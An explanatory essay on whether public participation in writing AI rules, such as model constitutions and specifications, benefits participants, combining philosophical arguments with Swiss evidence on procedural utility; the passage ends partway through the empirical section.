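# Public participation in setting AI values and its benefits for participants

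## Public input into AI rules and what it could give the people who take part

Public participation in setting AI values means asking people outside a company what rules its AI systems should follow. Since 2023, developers, governments and non-profit groups have done this through online votes, surveys and discussion panels. The usual argument for participation is that it leads to better rules, but it might also benefit the participants. They may value having had a say or gone through a fair process, even if the rules are exactly what the company's staff would have written. Whether that benefit is real and large enough to design for is a separate question from whether the public writes good rules.

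### How a written document shapes a model

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of writing. Developers then use further training to determine which requests the chatbot will refuse and how it will talk about topics such as elections. Some developers now write down their aims for this training. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document a Model Spec (specification).

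Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) describes the original training method, which has two phases. In the first, the model learns to criticise and rewrite its own answers using a list of principles. In the second, an AI compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, a job human contractors used to do, and training rewards the model for producing answers of that kind. Each comparison uses a single principle, such as "Choose the response that least endorses conspiracy theories", and every principle comes up many times during training. So a sentence that a member of the public adds to the list can become a test that is applied repeatedly. The method has since changed. The current constitution, of January 2026, is a long explanatory text, and Anthropic has Claude use it to generate practice conversations and rank possible responses for use in training.

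According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec's main readers are people, and staff train models towards it and test models against it. It contains a small set of hard rules that no user can override and a larger set of defaults, such as tone, that users can change.

Neither company claims that its models match the document. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind a new version of the Spec or accidentally teach the wrong thing, and that it can never cover every case. Even a successful suggestion therefore changes the document first and the chatbot only later and imperfectly, so participants will find it hard to tell from using the product whether their proposals had any effect.

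Staff normally write these documents. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from across the company approves the result. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people by name, together with "several Claude models" and many unnamed contributors. Anthropic also sought comments on the document from outside experts, but not from the general public.

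Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its first list of principles reflected its own choices as designers, and said it hoped to widen participation. In February of that year, the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had already launched its "alignment assemblies", its name for processes that gather public input for a decision about AI. It complained in *Alignment Assemblies* that a small share of the people AI will affect make the decisions for everyone else. In May, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic rule-making, because OpenAI held that no single individual, company or country should dictate how AI behaves. The results were not to be binding. The call suggested participant satisfaction as one measure of a good process, so the benefit to participants was considered, at least roughly, from the start.

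There was also a practical reason to seek public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) argues that the people a system may harm are well placed to recognise the harm, and that the values of existing models reflect a limited part of society. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026), an opinion piece by a former Meta employee, puts more emphasis on trust. It argues that Americans distrust both AI and the institutions in charge of it, and that systematic consultation could restore some trust.

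### Three ways of asking

Online voting on statements is the least demanding format. Participants mark short statements about how an AI should behave with "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and can then add statements for others to vote on. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this with 1,002 American adults and asked each person for 40 votes, according to the instructions reproduced by Huang and colleagues. At ten seconds a vote, that would take about seven minutes.

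Surveys of model responses start from examples instead of principles. Participants rank several possible chatbot answers to the same request and explain their ranking. Researchers then work out what rule would favour the answers people liked. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people each did this for 5 to 20 requests, with four answers per request. This presumably takes longer than clicking through statements.

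Panels take much more time. In a citizens' panel or assembly, residents chosen largely by lot learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative sample before and after briefing and small-group discussion. Citizens' panels usually have dozens of members, while deliberative polls have several hundred. The work takes days. Meta's forum on generative AI in October 2023 lasted two, according to the online publication Democracy Technologies.

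Despite their name, the alignment assemblies with Anthropic and OpenAI were online votes. Democracy Technologies judged that they fell short of what people usually expect of a citizens' assembly, partly because the final effect of the input was unclear. Spending seven minutes alone at a screen is very different from spending two days in discussion with strangers, and there is no reason to assume that a benefit found in one will occur in the other.

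### Four possible gains

Voice is the chance to express one's view to the people making a decision, whether or not it changes the decision. Influence is the extent to which participants' input changes the decision. Much of what follows depends on which one participants had, or believed they had.

Suppose a developer picks sixty residents by lot to decide how its chatbot should handle political questions. OpenAI asked its grant applicants nearly the same question, which was whether an assistant should stay neutral, refuse to answer or provide sources when users ask about a public figure's views. Suppose also that the staff's draft rule is to stay neutral and provide no sources.

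Panel members might notice, as the staff had not, that people who ask where a senator stands on a tax want to see the senator's own words. The developer then adds a requirement to cite sources, and millions of users get answers they prefer. This is a specification benefit, the gain from AI rules that fit people's values better because someone asked them. It can occur without any other benefit, even if the sessions were dull, the chair was rude, the developer told nobody about the sessions, and its claim to set the rule is no stronger than before.

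A public panel may endorse a company's draft AI rules word for word. If its members still go home glad that someone asked and listened, they have gained procedural utility, the well-being people get from how a decision is made, apart from its content. Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, sought to bring this idea into economics and argued that it might be an important source of well-being. A member can enjoy taking part and still think that a private company should not set such rules for a whole country.

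Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that those who made a decision were entitled to make it and made it fairly. If the staff had fixed the rule a month earlier and held the panel for show, the members would realize this and resent it, but newspaper readers who knew only that "citizens" had been involved would trust the rule more. The rule's perceived legitimacy would have risen among these readers even though the rule was the same, the participants had wasted a weekend, and nobody had gained any right to decide.

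Normative legitimacy concerns whether decision-makers are actually entitled to decide, whatever people believe. Suppose a legislature gives the panel lawful authority over the rule, and the panel follows a fair procedure and arrives at the staff's draft. Its members find the arguing miserable, and most of the public considers the process a publicity stunt. On many views of political authority, the decision is now more legitimate than when the staff made it alone, even though nobody is happier, better served or more trusting. Philosophers disagree about what gives someone the right to decide, and surveys cannot settle that disagreement.

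Writing about AI exercises often doesn't distinguish between these gains. OpenAI names greater legitimacy as a key goal of its survey but doesn't make clear whether it means the public's belief or the company's entitlement. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Huang and colleagues cite, proposes looking for principles that people widely consider fair, through a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. This is a normative standard, but he also predicts that people may then be happy with the result even where they disagree with it. A process could meet the standard and still leave people unhappy.

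### The procedural benefit as a quantity

A simple formula keeps the accounts separate. Let x stand for the rules adopted and p for the process that led to them. A person's welfare is then

W = u(x) + v(p)

where u(x) is what she gets from living with the rules and v(p) is what she gets from the process. If a developer replaces staff drafting (p₀, giving rules x₀) with a panel (p₁, giving rules x₁), her welfare changes by

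[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] + [v(p₁) − v(p₀)].

The specification benefit to a participant is the difference in u, and the procedural benefit is the change in v(p) with x held fixed. The two can have opposite signs. For example, a member who liked the staff draft and lost the vote might have a specification benefit of −2 and a procedural benefit of +1, which leaves her worse off overall.

*Beyond outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2005) distinguishes three sources of procedural utility, v(p): institutions as such, activities that people like or dislike for their own sake, and the way others treat them. All three could be present on a panel, and they have different implications for its design. If members mainly enjoyed the company and the conversation, the developer could have given them the same pleasure through another group activity, such as a book club. *The Relevance of Procedural Utility for Economics*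 (Benz) also separates procedural utility from concern for fair outcomes. A participant who is pleased that the political rule treats left and right alike is responding to the outcome, x, even if she writes "fairness" on the feedback form.

The formula has no term for normative legitimacy, which is not a kind of welfare, and it includes perceived legitimacy only to the extent that believing a process is fair makes a person feel better. It also assumes that the two parts can be added together. That may be false, since people who win may remember the process more fondly than people who lose, in which case the size of the procedural benefit depends on which x the researcher holds fixed. The two parts also reach different numbers of people. With 1,000 participants and 100 million users, the total benefits would be equal if better rules gave each user one hundred-thousandth of what the process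 gave each participant. This calculation leaves out any benefit to users who did not take part but like knowing that others did.

### Four ways to hold the rules fixed

In a real exercise, the rules and the public's part in setting them usually change together. Participants who say they are pleased may therefore be pleased with the rules rather than with having taken part. Researchers have four main ways to separate these effects, but none does so completely.

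One way to test whether people benefit from having a voice is to let them speak after the decision has been made. An experimenter fixes the outcome, invites some subjects to give their opinion, says nothing to the others and compares how the two groups feel. In the political-questions case, the developer would tell half of the sixty residents that the rule took effect last week, then ask for their views. Nothing they say can change the rule, so any difference between the groups comes from being able to speak. But if most of the benefit comes from the chance to influence the decision, this design won't detect that benefit. Some subjects may also not believe that the matter is closed, and others may take the invitation as an insult. Such a study may also ask only whether the procedure was fair, which doesn't measure well-being.

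A second approach compares people who live under the same rules with and without a say, typically citizens and resident foreigners in the same place. Because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as income, language and how settled they feel, researchers can get a better estimate by comparing across places. If citizens are happier where they have more rights to decide, and foreigners are happier there too but by a smaller margin, the difference between the two margins is the estimate of procedural utility. This estimate assumes that the same rules suit both groups equally well, which is doubtful when only citizens voted for them. Foreigners also choose where to settle, which could bias the comparison. Finally, the method measures the value of holding a right, which people may enjoy without ever using it.

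Researchers can also study only the people who lost, meaning those who wanted a different decision. Outcome favourability, or how far a decision matches what a person wanted, is low for all of them, so if losers who had a say are more content than losers who had none, getting their way cannot be the explanation. Public input exercises on AI do produce losers. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one team found, in every session, a small group who thought an assistant's answers on certain questions should never be restricted and who strongly disagreed with the majority's choice. Researchers often measure losers' consent, which is their acceptance of the decision, but people can accept a decision out of resignation without feeling any better. Losers with a say may also have won small concessions, which would make the outcome slightly more favourable to them.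 Studying only losers also leaves out the effect on winners, for whom the process may have mattered more or less.

The last design measures how much money people will give up to make a decision themselves. Subjects can make a choice or delegate it, and the experimenter raises the payoff from delegating until they do. If a subject expects $10 from choosing for herself and delegates only when the alternative is worth $11.50, she valued making the choice at $1.50 beyond its results. Overconfidence can produce the same figure, because a subject who overrates her own judgement expects a better outcome from choosing herself, so a careful study has to measure what she expects from each option. The figure also reflects what people want beforehand, and they may pay for control and be no happier for having it. The larger problem in applying these results to AI rules is that subjects pay for sole control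 over a choice of their own, whereas a participant in an online vote has one voice among a thousand on rules that will apply to millions of other people.

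## Philosophical arguments about whether taking part is good in itself

The case for designing public exercises around the people who take part, even if the rules get no better, rests on three premises:

1. A say in the rules that govern one's life serves one's interests in autonomy, competence and equal standing, whatever the group decides.
2. Public exercises on AI give participants a real say.
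3. The gain to participants is large enough to justify the cost.

If all three hold, a developer has a reason to ask the public even if its staff could write equally good rules alone. Most of the philosophical argument is about the value of having a say. Most of it was also written about elections, so it needs some adjusting to apply to a chatbot.

### What a say might be good for

The simplest defence of the first premise appeals to welfare. Frey and colleagues trace procedural utility to three needs, which they take from psychology and regard as innate. Autonomy is the experience of organising one's own actions and making things happen. Competence is feeling capable and effective, and relatedness is feeling connected to others and respected as a member of a group. Procedures affect these needs because people learn something about themselves from how they are treated. If engineers answer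 a retired bus driver's questions seriously, she learns that they consider her opinion worth having, whether or not the rule on political questions changes.

This supports some exercises more than others. Seven minutes of clicking "agree" and "disagree" might make a person feel included, but it seems unlikely to make her feel especially capable. Two days of questioning experts could make her feel more capable, or less so if she can't follow them.

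Frey and colleagues consider the objection that satisfaction with a process is just another outcome. They agree that it is if "outcome" covers everything people value, but reply that economists in practice mean things like income, and that a separate name is useful. They compare it to transaction costs, which were always costs but which economists understood better once they had a term for them. That answer may be good enough for economics, but it creates a problem for the philosophical argument, because it makes the participant's satisfaction one more result of the process, which a person who cares only about results can also count.

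A second defence is that taking part educates people. John Stuart Mill thought that people who serve on juries or hold local office have to weigh interests other than their own and become better citizens for it. Carole Pateman argued in 1970 that people learn to participate by participating, above all at work, and that they gain confidence in their ability to affect decisions. An AI panel could plausibly have some of this effect, since few people have had to think about how a machine should treat users they disagree with. But Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, points out that groups can also make their members worse through group-think, in which members reinforce each other's biases. He says he would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it than if it were unanimous.

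The third defence concerns equal standing, and it doesn't depend on how anyone feels. Thomas Christiano argues from the fact that people misjudge one another's interests and tend to favour their own. A citizen without a vote would have to trust that her rulers were treating her as an equal, but she can see whether she has an equal vote. Niko Kolodny's version is about relationships. If some people can decide for everyone and the rest have no influence over them, the people who decide stand above the rest, however kindly they decide. An equal opportunity to influence the decision removes that inequality.

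In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) apply a similar idea to AI. They use the political theorist Iris Marion Young's definition of domination: a person is dominated if others can determine the conditions of her action and she has no such power over them. Search engines and social media feeds shape what millions of people see and do, so the paper argues that these systems dominate their users unless the users have some democratic control over them. Developers should therefore listen to the people they affect and take what they hear seriously, even if listening doesn't improve the system.

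Wielinga and Buijsman also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which groups could discuss and change an algorithm's division of goods. Participants judged the division fairer when they had this power, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Having a say thus seems to benefit people even when the outcome stays the same. However, Wielinga and Buijsman concede that the discussion may instead have convinced people that the division was already the best available.

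According to the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Democracy*, one traditional claim is that coercion or authority is legitimate only if the people subject to it count as makers of the rules. This equal-standing argument is harder to apply to a chatbot. A chatbot that won't discuss a senator does not fine or imprison anyone, and its user can switch to a rival product. The argument is stronger if all the rivals follow similar rules, or if a benefits office requires people to use the chatbot to get their money. It is weak for many of the things a model specification covers, such as tone, because a rule about how often a chatbot apologises hardly governs anyone's life.

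Appealing to autonomy is also odd here because panel members mostly write rules for other people. Kapelner, a political philosopher, doubts that arguments from either autonomy or equality can support a strong commitment to democracy. He proposes that its value lies in citizens working for one another's good by ruling justly together. This seems to better describe what a conscientious panel member is doing, but it no longer locates the value in what she gains from taking part.

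### The reply that only results matter

Richard Arneson denies that people are owed a say regardless of the consequences. In *Debate*, a defence of the purely instrumental account of democracy, he argues that when democratic government is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (Arneson, 2009) opens with Bertolt Brecht's line that "things belong to people who are good for them", which Arneson applies to political power. On his view, a vote gives its holder some power over others, and wanting that power, or feeling slighted without it, does not entitle her to it.

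If the staff's rule on political questions would serve users better than the panel's, Arneson's test almost certainly favours the staff, because users vastly outnumber panel members. But the question here is which procedure to choose when both lead to equally good rules. If the two cost the same and the panel leaves its sixty members better off, someone who judges procedures by their consequences for people should prefer the panel. So Arneson's argument doesn't defeat the welfare or educative defence of taking part, but it makes each depend on how large the benefits to participants are.

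Arneson and defenders of equal standing disagree about whether it wrongs people to subject them to power they can't influence, even when its holder uses it well. A survey of participants would not settle this question. Defenders of equal standing can point out that people disagree about which consequences are better, and that somebody has to judge. If the developer judges alone, users live under its opinion of what is good for them. Arneson can answer that some opinions are more accurate than others, and that users have more interest in good rules than in who wrote them.

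Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) criticizes the argument that political participation is valuable as a symbol. Many people think that an equal vote expresses respect and that denying someone the vote is an insult. Brennan replies that votes have this meaning because societies have given it to them. Few patients, for example, feel insulted that they have no vote on which antibiotics their hospital stocks. Brennan argues that if a symbol leads to bad decisions, people should find another way to show respect.

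Brennan's argument has more force against AI exercises than against elections. Taking away a citizen's vote would insult her today, whatever the origin of the custom, but there is no custom of consulting people about chatbot rules, and most people have never expected to be asked. Developers who describe their exercises as democratic may help to create one, and leaving people out could then slight them. Brennan's argument does not answer Kolodny's, though, because a developer's power over its users depends on what it can do to them, and that power would remain even if nobody attached any meaning to it.

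Ahlstrom-Vij, another instrumentalist, worries about too much participation. He draws on the philosopher Robert Talisse's view that polarisation results from an expansive idea of where democracy belongs, combined with people's tendency to sort themselves into like-minded groups. Talisse wants to protect some non-political spaces. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks people should go further and stop treating democracy as valuable in itself. If taking part were good regardless of its results, there would be no obvious limit to where it should extend, and even the manners of an AI homework assistant would become a political issue.

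### Elster's objection that the benefits are by-products

Elster accepts that political activity can be deeply satisfying, but objects to making satisfaction its purpose. He attributes to theorists of participation from Mill to Pateman the view that the main point of politics is its effect on the people who engage in it, and he calls this view self-defeating. He argues that benefits such as self-respect come to people who are working seriously at something else, and disappear if people make them the main aim.

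Elster gives the example of a chess player who claims to play for elegance and not to win. He says the player is fooling himself, because only a way of winning can be elegant. His political example is Chartism, the nineteenth-century British movement for wider voting rights. In 1980 an interviewer asked the historian E. P. Thompson whether a rally in Trafalgar Square would have any impact. Thompson said this was not really the point, and that Chartism had been terribly good for the Chartists even though they never got their Charter. Elster replies that no Chartist would have said so. He argues that they joined the struggle because they thought they might win, and that their self-respect came from how seriously they pursued the Charter.

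He adds that an observer can look back at an institution and praise its side effects, as Tocqueville did with American democracy, but that it is incoherent to recommend the institution publicly beforehand on the same grounds. A developer who did this would have to tell its sixty residents that making recommendations will do them good but won't improve the rules. A resident who believed this would have little reason to think hard about neutrality and sources, and without that effort she would gain no self-respect either.

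Elster's objection doesn't apply to every benefit, because people can gain some benefits by aiming at them. A person can join a panel to meet people and succeed, and students often set out to learn things and do. The objection is strongest for self-respect and the sense of competence. It probably extends to feeling respected, since an engineer who nods along to make residents feel listened to isn't really listening. Elster's claim is also a psychological one, which he supports with examples, but students in mock parliaments often argue very seriously over motions that will bind nobody, even though they know the organisers' purpose is education.

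The mock parliament suggests a reply: the designer can aim at the benefits while the participants aim at the decision. Elster partly accepts this, saying that constitution-makers may secretly have such side effects in mind but cannot coherently invoke them in public. On his account, the reply works only if the designer hides the motive. That is unattractive for a developer, because it would be telling residents that it needed their help with the rules while privately expecting none.

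A developer that convenes a panel to benefit its members may not need to hide that motive. A head teacher can fund a chess club because chess improves concentration, tell everyone so, and the pupils will still try to beat each other, because the rules of chess determine who wins, whatever the head teacher cares about. With a panel, however, the developer controls what happens to the recommendation, and if it doesn't care about the decision, the members have nothing to get right. They can seriously try to reach the right decision only if the developer has committed beforehand to giving their conclusion real weight. The developer can then be open about its other motives, much as a state can say that jury service educates citizens and still expect jurors to attend to the evidence, because their verdict counts.

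The jury case also involves a defendant, who has no counterpart in Elster's examples. She would be right to object if the state justified her trial by its benefits for the jurors, because she is owed a procedure that aims at the correct verdict. Users are in a similar position when a panel decides how a chatbot will treat them, and they have a fair complaint against any developer that accepts worse rules to give panel members a better experience. But if a developer expects several procedures to produce equally good rules, it can openly and without incoherence choose the one that is best for the participants.

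### Three cases

Three imaginary cases separate the feeling of having a say, actual influence and better rules.

| Case | Do participants feel heard? | Do they have influence? | Do the rules fit people better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A panel whose input the developer discards | Yes | No | No |
| A perfect predictor that asks nobody | No | No | Yes |
| A tedious panel with binding power | No | Yes | No |

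In the case of the discarded input, a friendly facilitator takes careful notes for two days, the panel members go home pleased, and the developer throws the notes away. If well-being is a matter of how people feel, roughly as Frey and colleagues treat it, the members have gained something. Many philosophers would say they have gained very little. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, and argued that most would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not merely feel as if they had done them. Similarly, the panel members wanted someone to listen to them, but got only the feeling of being heard. Wielinga and Buijsman reach the same verdict for a different reason, since they hold that giving people a say does not make a procedure just if nobody takes that say seriously.

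Even someone who counts only feelings must consider that the members might learn they were deceived. Suppose each member gains 1 unit of well-being if she never learns the truth and loses 4 if she does, and let p be the probability that she learns it. Her expected gain is (1 − p) − 4p, or 1 − 5p, which is positive only when p is below one in five. The numbers are invented, but when developers publish their rules, it is fairly easy to check whether they include a recommendation, and resentment at tokenism may well last longer than the memory of a pleasant weekend. The developer could instead read the notes, reject the recommendations and write to the members with its reasons. The members would then have had voice without influence, but nobody would have deceived them.

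Suppose sixty people sit on a tedious panel. The briefing lasts nine hours, and the members dislike each other. Their vote binds the developer, however, and they replace the staff's rule with another that suits users exactly as well. On the welfare account, the panel was a mistake because it made sixty people unhappy and benefited nobody. A defender of equal standing will think it achieved something, because for once the people subject to a rule had power over it.

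Having power may not have been good for the members themselves, who might trade it for a free afternoon without regret. It is more natural to say that they were owed the power than that they enjoyed it or profited from it. If so, the strongest argument for taking part supports giving participants a real say, even if they hate it, rather than designing for their sense of having one.

In the predictor thought experiment, a machine predicts exactly which constitution the public would write after full discussion, and writes it word for word without asking anyone. The rules are better than the staff's draft. If only results for users matter, nothing is missing, and the public has saved a great deal of time. If something does seem to be missing, it must be something other than the content of the rules.

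Taking part may be good in itself because it gives people influence. The predictor's constitution does depend on people's values, since the predictor would have written different rules for a different public. Kolodny calls this kind of match "correspondence" and distinguishes it from influence, which requires that people affect the decision by their own choices. A parent who always buys the shoes her son would have picked gives him correspondence but not influence. The developer can also switch the predictor off, and users have no means of stopping it, so they have rules that suit them only as long as the developer keeps the predictor running.

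New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* similarly criticizes how technology companies use the word "democratize". Wider access to AI, or a wider distribution of its benefits, may be good, but the essay argues that the core of democracy is a fair, free and equal procedure for deciding matters of public concern. Even if the predictor distributed benefits perfectly, that procedure would be missing.

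### What simulated participants could replace

Developers can already build a crude version of the predictor by asking a language model to answer as if it were a sixty-year-old farmer or a nineteen-year-old student. Simulating a thousand participants this way costs much less than consulting a thousand people. Whether something would be lost by replacing people with simulations depends on which of the three things the developer wanted from the public.

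If the goal is better rules, simulating the public could substitute for consulting it, to the extent that the simulation is accurate. Developers could use it to find objections to a draft, spot confusing wording and explore how different groups might react. But accuracy is hard to ensure, because developers can only check a simulated public against a real one. They have to keep asking some people, and ask again as opinions change.

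A deeper problem with simulating a panel is that many people have no settled view about how a chatbot should handle questions about a senator. They would form one in discussion, and it might depend on the briefing, the chair, or who spoke first. Whoever runs the simulation has to pick one of many possible discussions, whereas members of a real panel can complain if the briefing is slanted. Even a perfect simulation would produce rules that suit the views people would have held after a discussion they never had. Actual users, who have not changed their minds, might find those rules baffling.

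Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* raises two objections to an AI system that identifies people's judgements. The first is that nothing ensures people formed those judgements through informed debate among free and equal citizens. The second is that democracy is also a process of collective decision for which citizens are accountable. A good enough simulation might meet the first objection by modelling the debate, but it can't meet the second because no citizen has decided anything. If the rules turn out badly, the public can fairly say that it had no part in making them.

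Simulating participants cannot give procedural utility to people who did not take part. In the formula W = u(x) + v(p), simulation may raise u(x), the utility from the outcome, but it leaves v(p), the utility from the procedure, the same as if staff had drafted the rules, apart from whatever people feel on hearing that a company consulted imitations of them. Simulation also cannot educate the people it imitates, because Mill's juror learns by serving and would learn nothing from an accurate model of herself serving. A developer that would see no loss in replacing its panel with a sufficiently accurate simulation wanted the panel for its effect on the rules, which is a respectable reason to hold one but does not depend on taking part being good in itself.

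### Whether the exercises give a real say

Whether AI exercises give people a real say depends on both a participant's influence within the group and the group's influence on the developer. Suppose 1,001 people vote online on a statement, and each of the others is as likely to agree as to disagree. The chance that the others split evenly, leaving the last person's vote to decide the result, is about 2.5%. In a panel of 61 it is about 10%. If each of the others has a 60% chance of agreeing, the panel member's chance of deciding the result falls to about 3%, and the online voter's to less than one in a billion. These figures must then be multiplied by the probability that the developer does what the group says. A panel member can also point out something that everyone else has missed, a kind of influence that voting formulas don't measure. An online voter can do this only by adding a statement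 and hoping that others see it.

People can lack a say even in a process that philosophers would call fair. In his 2020 paper on AI and values, Iason Gabriel considers three ways to find principles that people who disagree about morality could all accept as fair. Developers could look for values that different traditions already share, such as human rights. They could ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Or they could combine people's actual views, for instance by voting. Gabriel argues against imposing one group's values on everyone else, which gives developers good reason to consult widely. But a scholar could use the first two methods without consulting anyone, and people have no say in an agreement that is only hypothetical.

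Abiri (2024) argues in *Public Constitutional AI* that AI lacks legitimacy for two reasons. People can't follow its reasoning, and it doesn't belong to any political community whose shared judgement could give its decisions authority. A published constitution such as Anthropic's helps with the first problem, because the public can at least inspect the principles, but not with the second, because the principles are still the company's own and are meant for humanity in general, which is not a self-governing people.

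His remedy is for each jurisdiction to write its own AI constitution. After a public education campaign, anyone could contribute ideas through hearings and consultations. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives would then draft the text, shielded from excessive publicity so that its members could bargain. The public would debate the draft and decide whether to ratify it, perhaps by referendum. The law would then require developers to train the most capable models on the constitution, or give them strong incentives to do so. An "AI Court" would build up precedents for training later models.

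This would give people a real say by almost any standard. Abiri calls it a thought experiment, and it assumes that AI will transform power relationships and that constitutional training works as its developers claim. American courts might also treat a compulsory AI constitution as compelled speech, a question he leaves open.

Abiri's argument also gives only limited support to the claim that taking part benefits participants. He wants citizens to see themselves as having written the rules, and his model is the US Constitution, which no living person drafted. Americans who feel that it is theirs do so because they can argue about its meaning, vote and go to court. On this account, the benefit of authorship belongs to a whole community with continuing rights, including people who never sat on a panel. Abiri also values "sociological legitimacy". He writes that it depends on whether citizens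 believe that the principles make decisions fairer, not on whether they do, so a successful advertising campaign might produce it.

The exercises that developers actually run fall between a library and a referendum. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participatory AI, holds that activities run by private actors cannot replace democratic politics and should not appear to do so. It warns of co-optation, noting that colonial powers used traditional participatory structures to claim legitimacy. The exercises may still be worth something to participants, since a company can give its customers real influence over a product without having any public authority to share. But that influence lasts only as long as the company's goodwill, so it is a poor remedy for the inequality that concerns Christiano and Kolodny. The premise is true of some exercises in a modest sense, but the equal-standing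 argument needs secure power, and for that argument the premise is probably false of any exercise that a developer can ignore.

### Whether the gain is worth the cost

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes broader and deeper public participation in AI governance. He argues that the call for participation does not answer any real demand for legitimation, and that participation duplicates existing structures of government. He also argues that it uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices, that it is morally short-sighted and creates moral problems of its own, and that it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive bodies that already make collective decisions more democratic. For AI rules, this might mean a regulator that is properly accountable to elected politicians, rather than a panel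 at the developer's office.

Much depends on Himmelreich's claim about legitimation. Wielinga and Buijsman report his view that AI never has a pervasive impact by itself, because it is always part of an institution that already has the relevant power. They reply that social networks and search engines have their impact only because of their algorithms. A chatbot company is an even better example, since it had no power over anyone before it had a model. Himmelreich's argument about duplication is stronger. Wielinga and Buijsman themselves accept that a system does not dominate people if their elected government ordered its use, although it may still oppress groups to whom nobody listened. A developer's panel can therefore add less to people's equal standing where a legislature has regulated chatbots.

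His point about resources applies here, because the most marginalised people often lack the time, money and connections to take part. An open invitation therefore tends to reach those who already have influence. Elster made a similar observation about demanding forms of political discussion. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and finding other ways to represent people who can't attend. They also warn of what they call epistemic exploitation, in which people from affected groups do hard intellectual work on a committee that mainly helps the owner of an AI system introduce it more smoothly and profitably. Pay makes this less exploitative. They conclude that it is unfair to ask people to participate if their participation can't be effective.

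Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that seem plausible but that they consider misconceived, though they grant that democratising AI may have drawbacks. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, answers the objection that participation costs too much by noting that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure. It proposes matching spending to the system's risk and weighing it against the losses from harmful or illegitimate deployments, including lost trust and later repairs. To address the worry that citizens lack expertise, it proposes that residents have power over objectives and acceptable risks while experts work within those limits. These are sensible replies, but the savings in the first are good results of participation, so they give no reason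 to involve the public to a developer that expects the same rules and the same level of trust either way.

For that developer, the cost looks hard to justify. Paying sixty people $25 an hour for two eight-hour days comes to $24,000. Suppose that travel, rooms, facilitators and preparing balanced briefings bring the total to $180,000, or $3,000 per member. The experience would have to be remarkable for most members to prefer it to a cheque for $3,000. An online vote costs far less per person but probably also gives each person much less.

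If the developer is going to hold the panel anyway because it hopes for better rules, it will pay for the rooms and facilitators regardless, so the benefit to participants has to justify only what the developer does extra for them. Writing to all sixty members to explain which of their recommendations the developer adopted, and why it rejected the others, might take one employee a week. A small gain in well-being would justify that, and researchers have tried to measure whether having a say produces even that much.

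## Whether having a say raises well-being: evidence from politics and the laboratory

Most research on whether having a say makes people better off is about settings other than AI. Economists have compared Swiss cantons, one economist changed how Indonesian villages choose their public works, and psychologists have let students comment on decisions that were already final. These studies use the designs described above for separating process from outcome, but they measure different things: life satisfaction, satisfaction with a particular programme, ratings of fairness, money, or acceptance of a decision. Only life satisfaction is well-being in the ordinary sense, and the evidence that having a say improves it is weaker than the evidence for the other measures.

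### Swiss cantons and their foreign residents

In Switzerland's 26 cantons, or states, citizens can force public votes to change the canton's laws or constitution, or to block new laws or spending. Cantons differ in how many signatures this takes and how long citizens have to collect them. Frey and Stutzer (2000), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, found that people reported higher well-being where direct democracy and local autonomy were stronger. They suggested that policies in these cantons may be closer to what voters want, which would raise u(x), and that people may value the opportunity to take part, which would raise v(p). A simple comparison of cantons can't separate these two effects.

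In their 2005 paper, Frey and Stutzer tried to separate them with the comparison between citizens and resident foreigners described earlier. Foreigners made up 18.5% of the population in the early 1990s. The method subtracts twice, which is easiest to follow with invented numbers:

| Average life satisfaction (invented numbers) | Canton with few rights | Canton with many rights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
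| Citizens | 7.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Foreigners | 6.5 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Gap between them | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Citizens are 1.0 points more satisfied in the canton with many rights. Foreigners are 0.6 points more satisfied there, although they can't vote in either canton, so their 0.6 must come from something else, such as better government or nicer surroundings. If the same things also add 0.6 to citizens' satisfaction, the remaining 0.4 is the method's estimate of what the right to take part adds. In the notation used earlier, the difference is Δu + Δv for citizens and Δu for foreigners, so subtracting the second from the first leaves Δv.

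The real figures come from interviews conducted between 1992 and 1994, in which more than 6,000 residents rated their satisfaction with life as a whole on a ten-point scale. Frey and Stutzer scored each canton's rights from 1 to 6 and counted a score below 4 as weak.

| Average life satisfaction (actual figures) | Weak rights | Strong rights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 8.18 | 8.40 | 0.23 |
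| Foreigners | 7.63 | 7.60 | −0.02 |
| Gap between them | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Foreigners were no more satisfied where citizens had strong rights, so under this method all of the citizens' advantage counts as procedural. However, the estimate of 0.25 points is imprecise. Its standard error of 0.13 gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.51.

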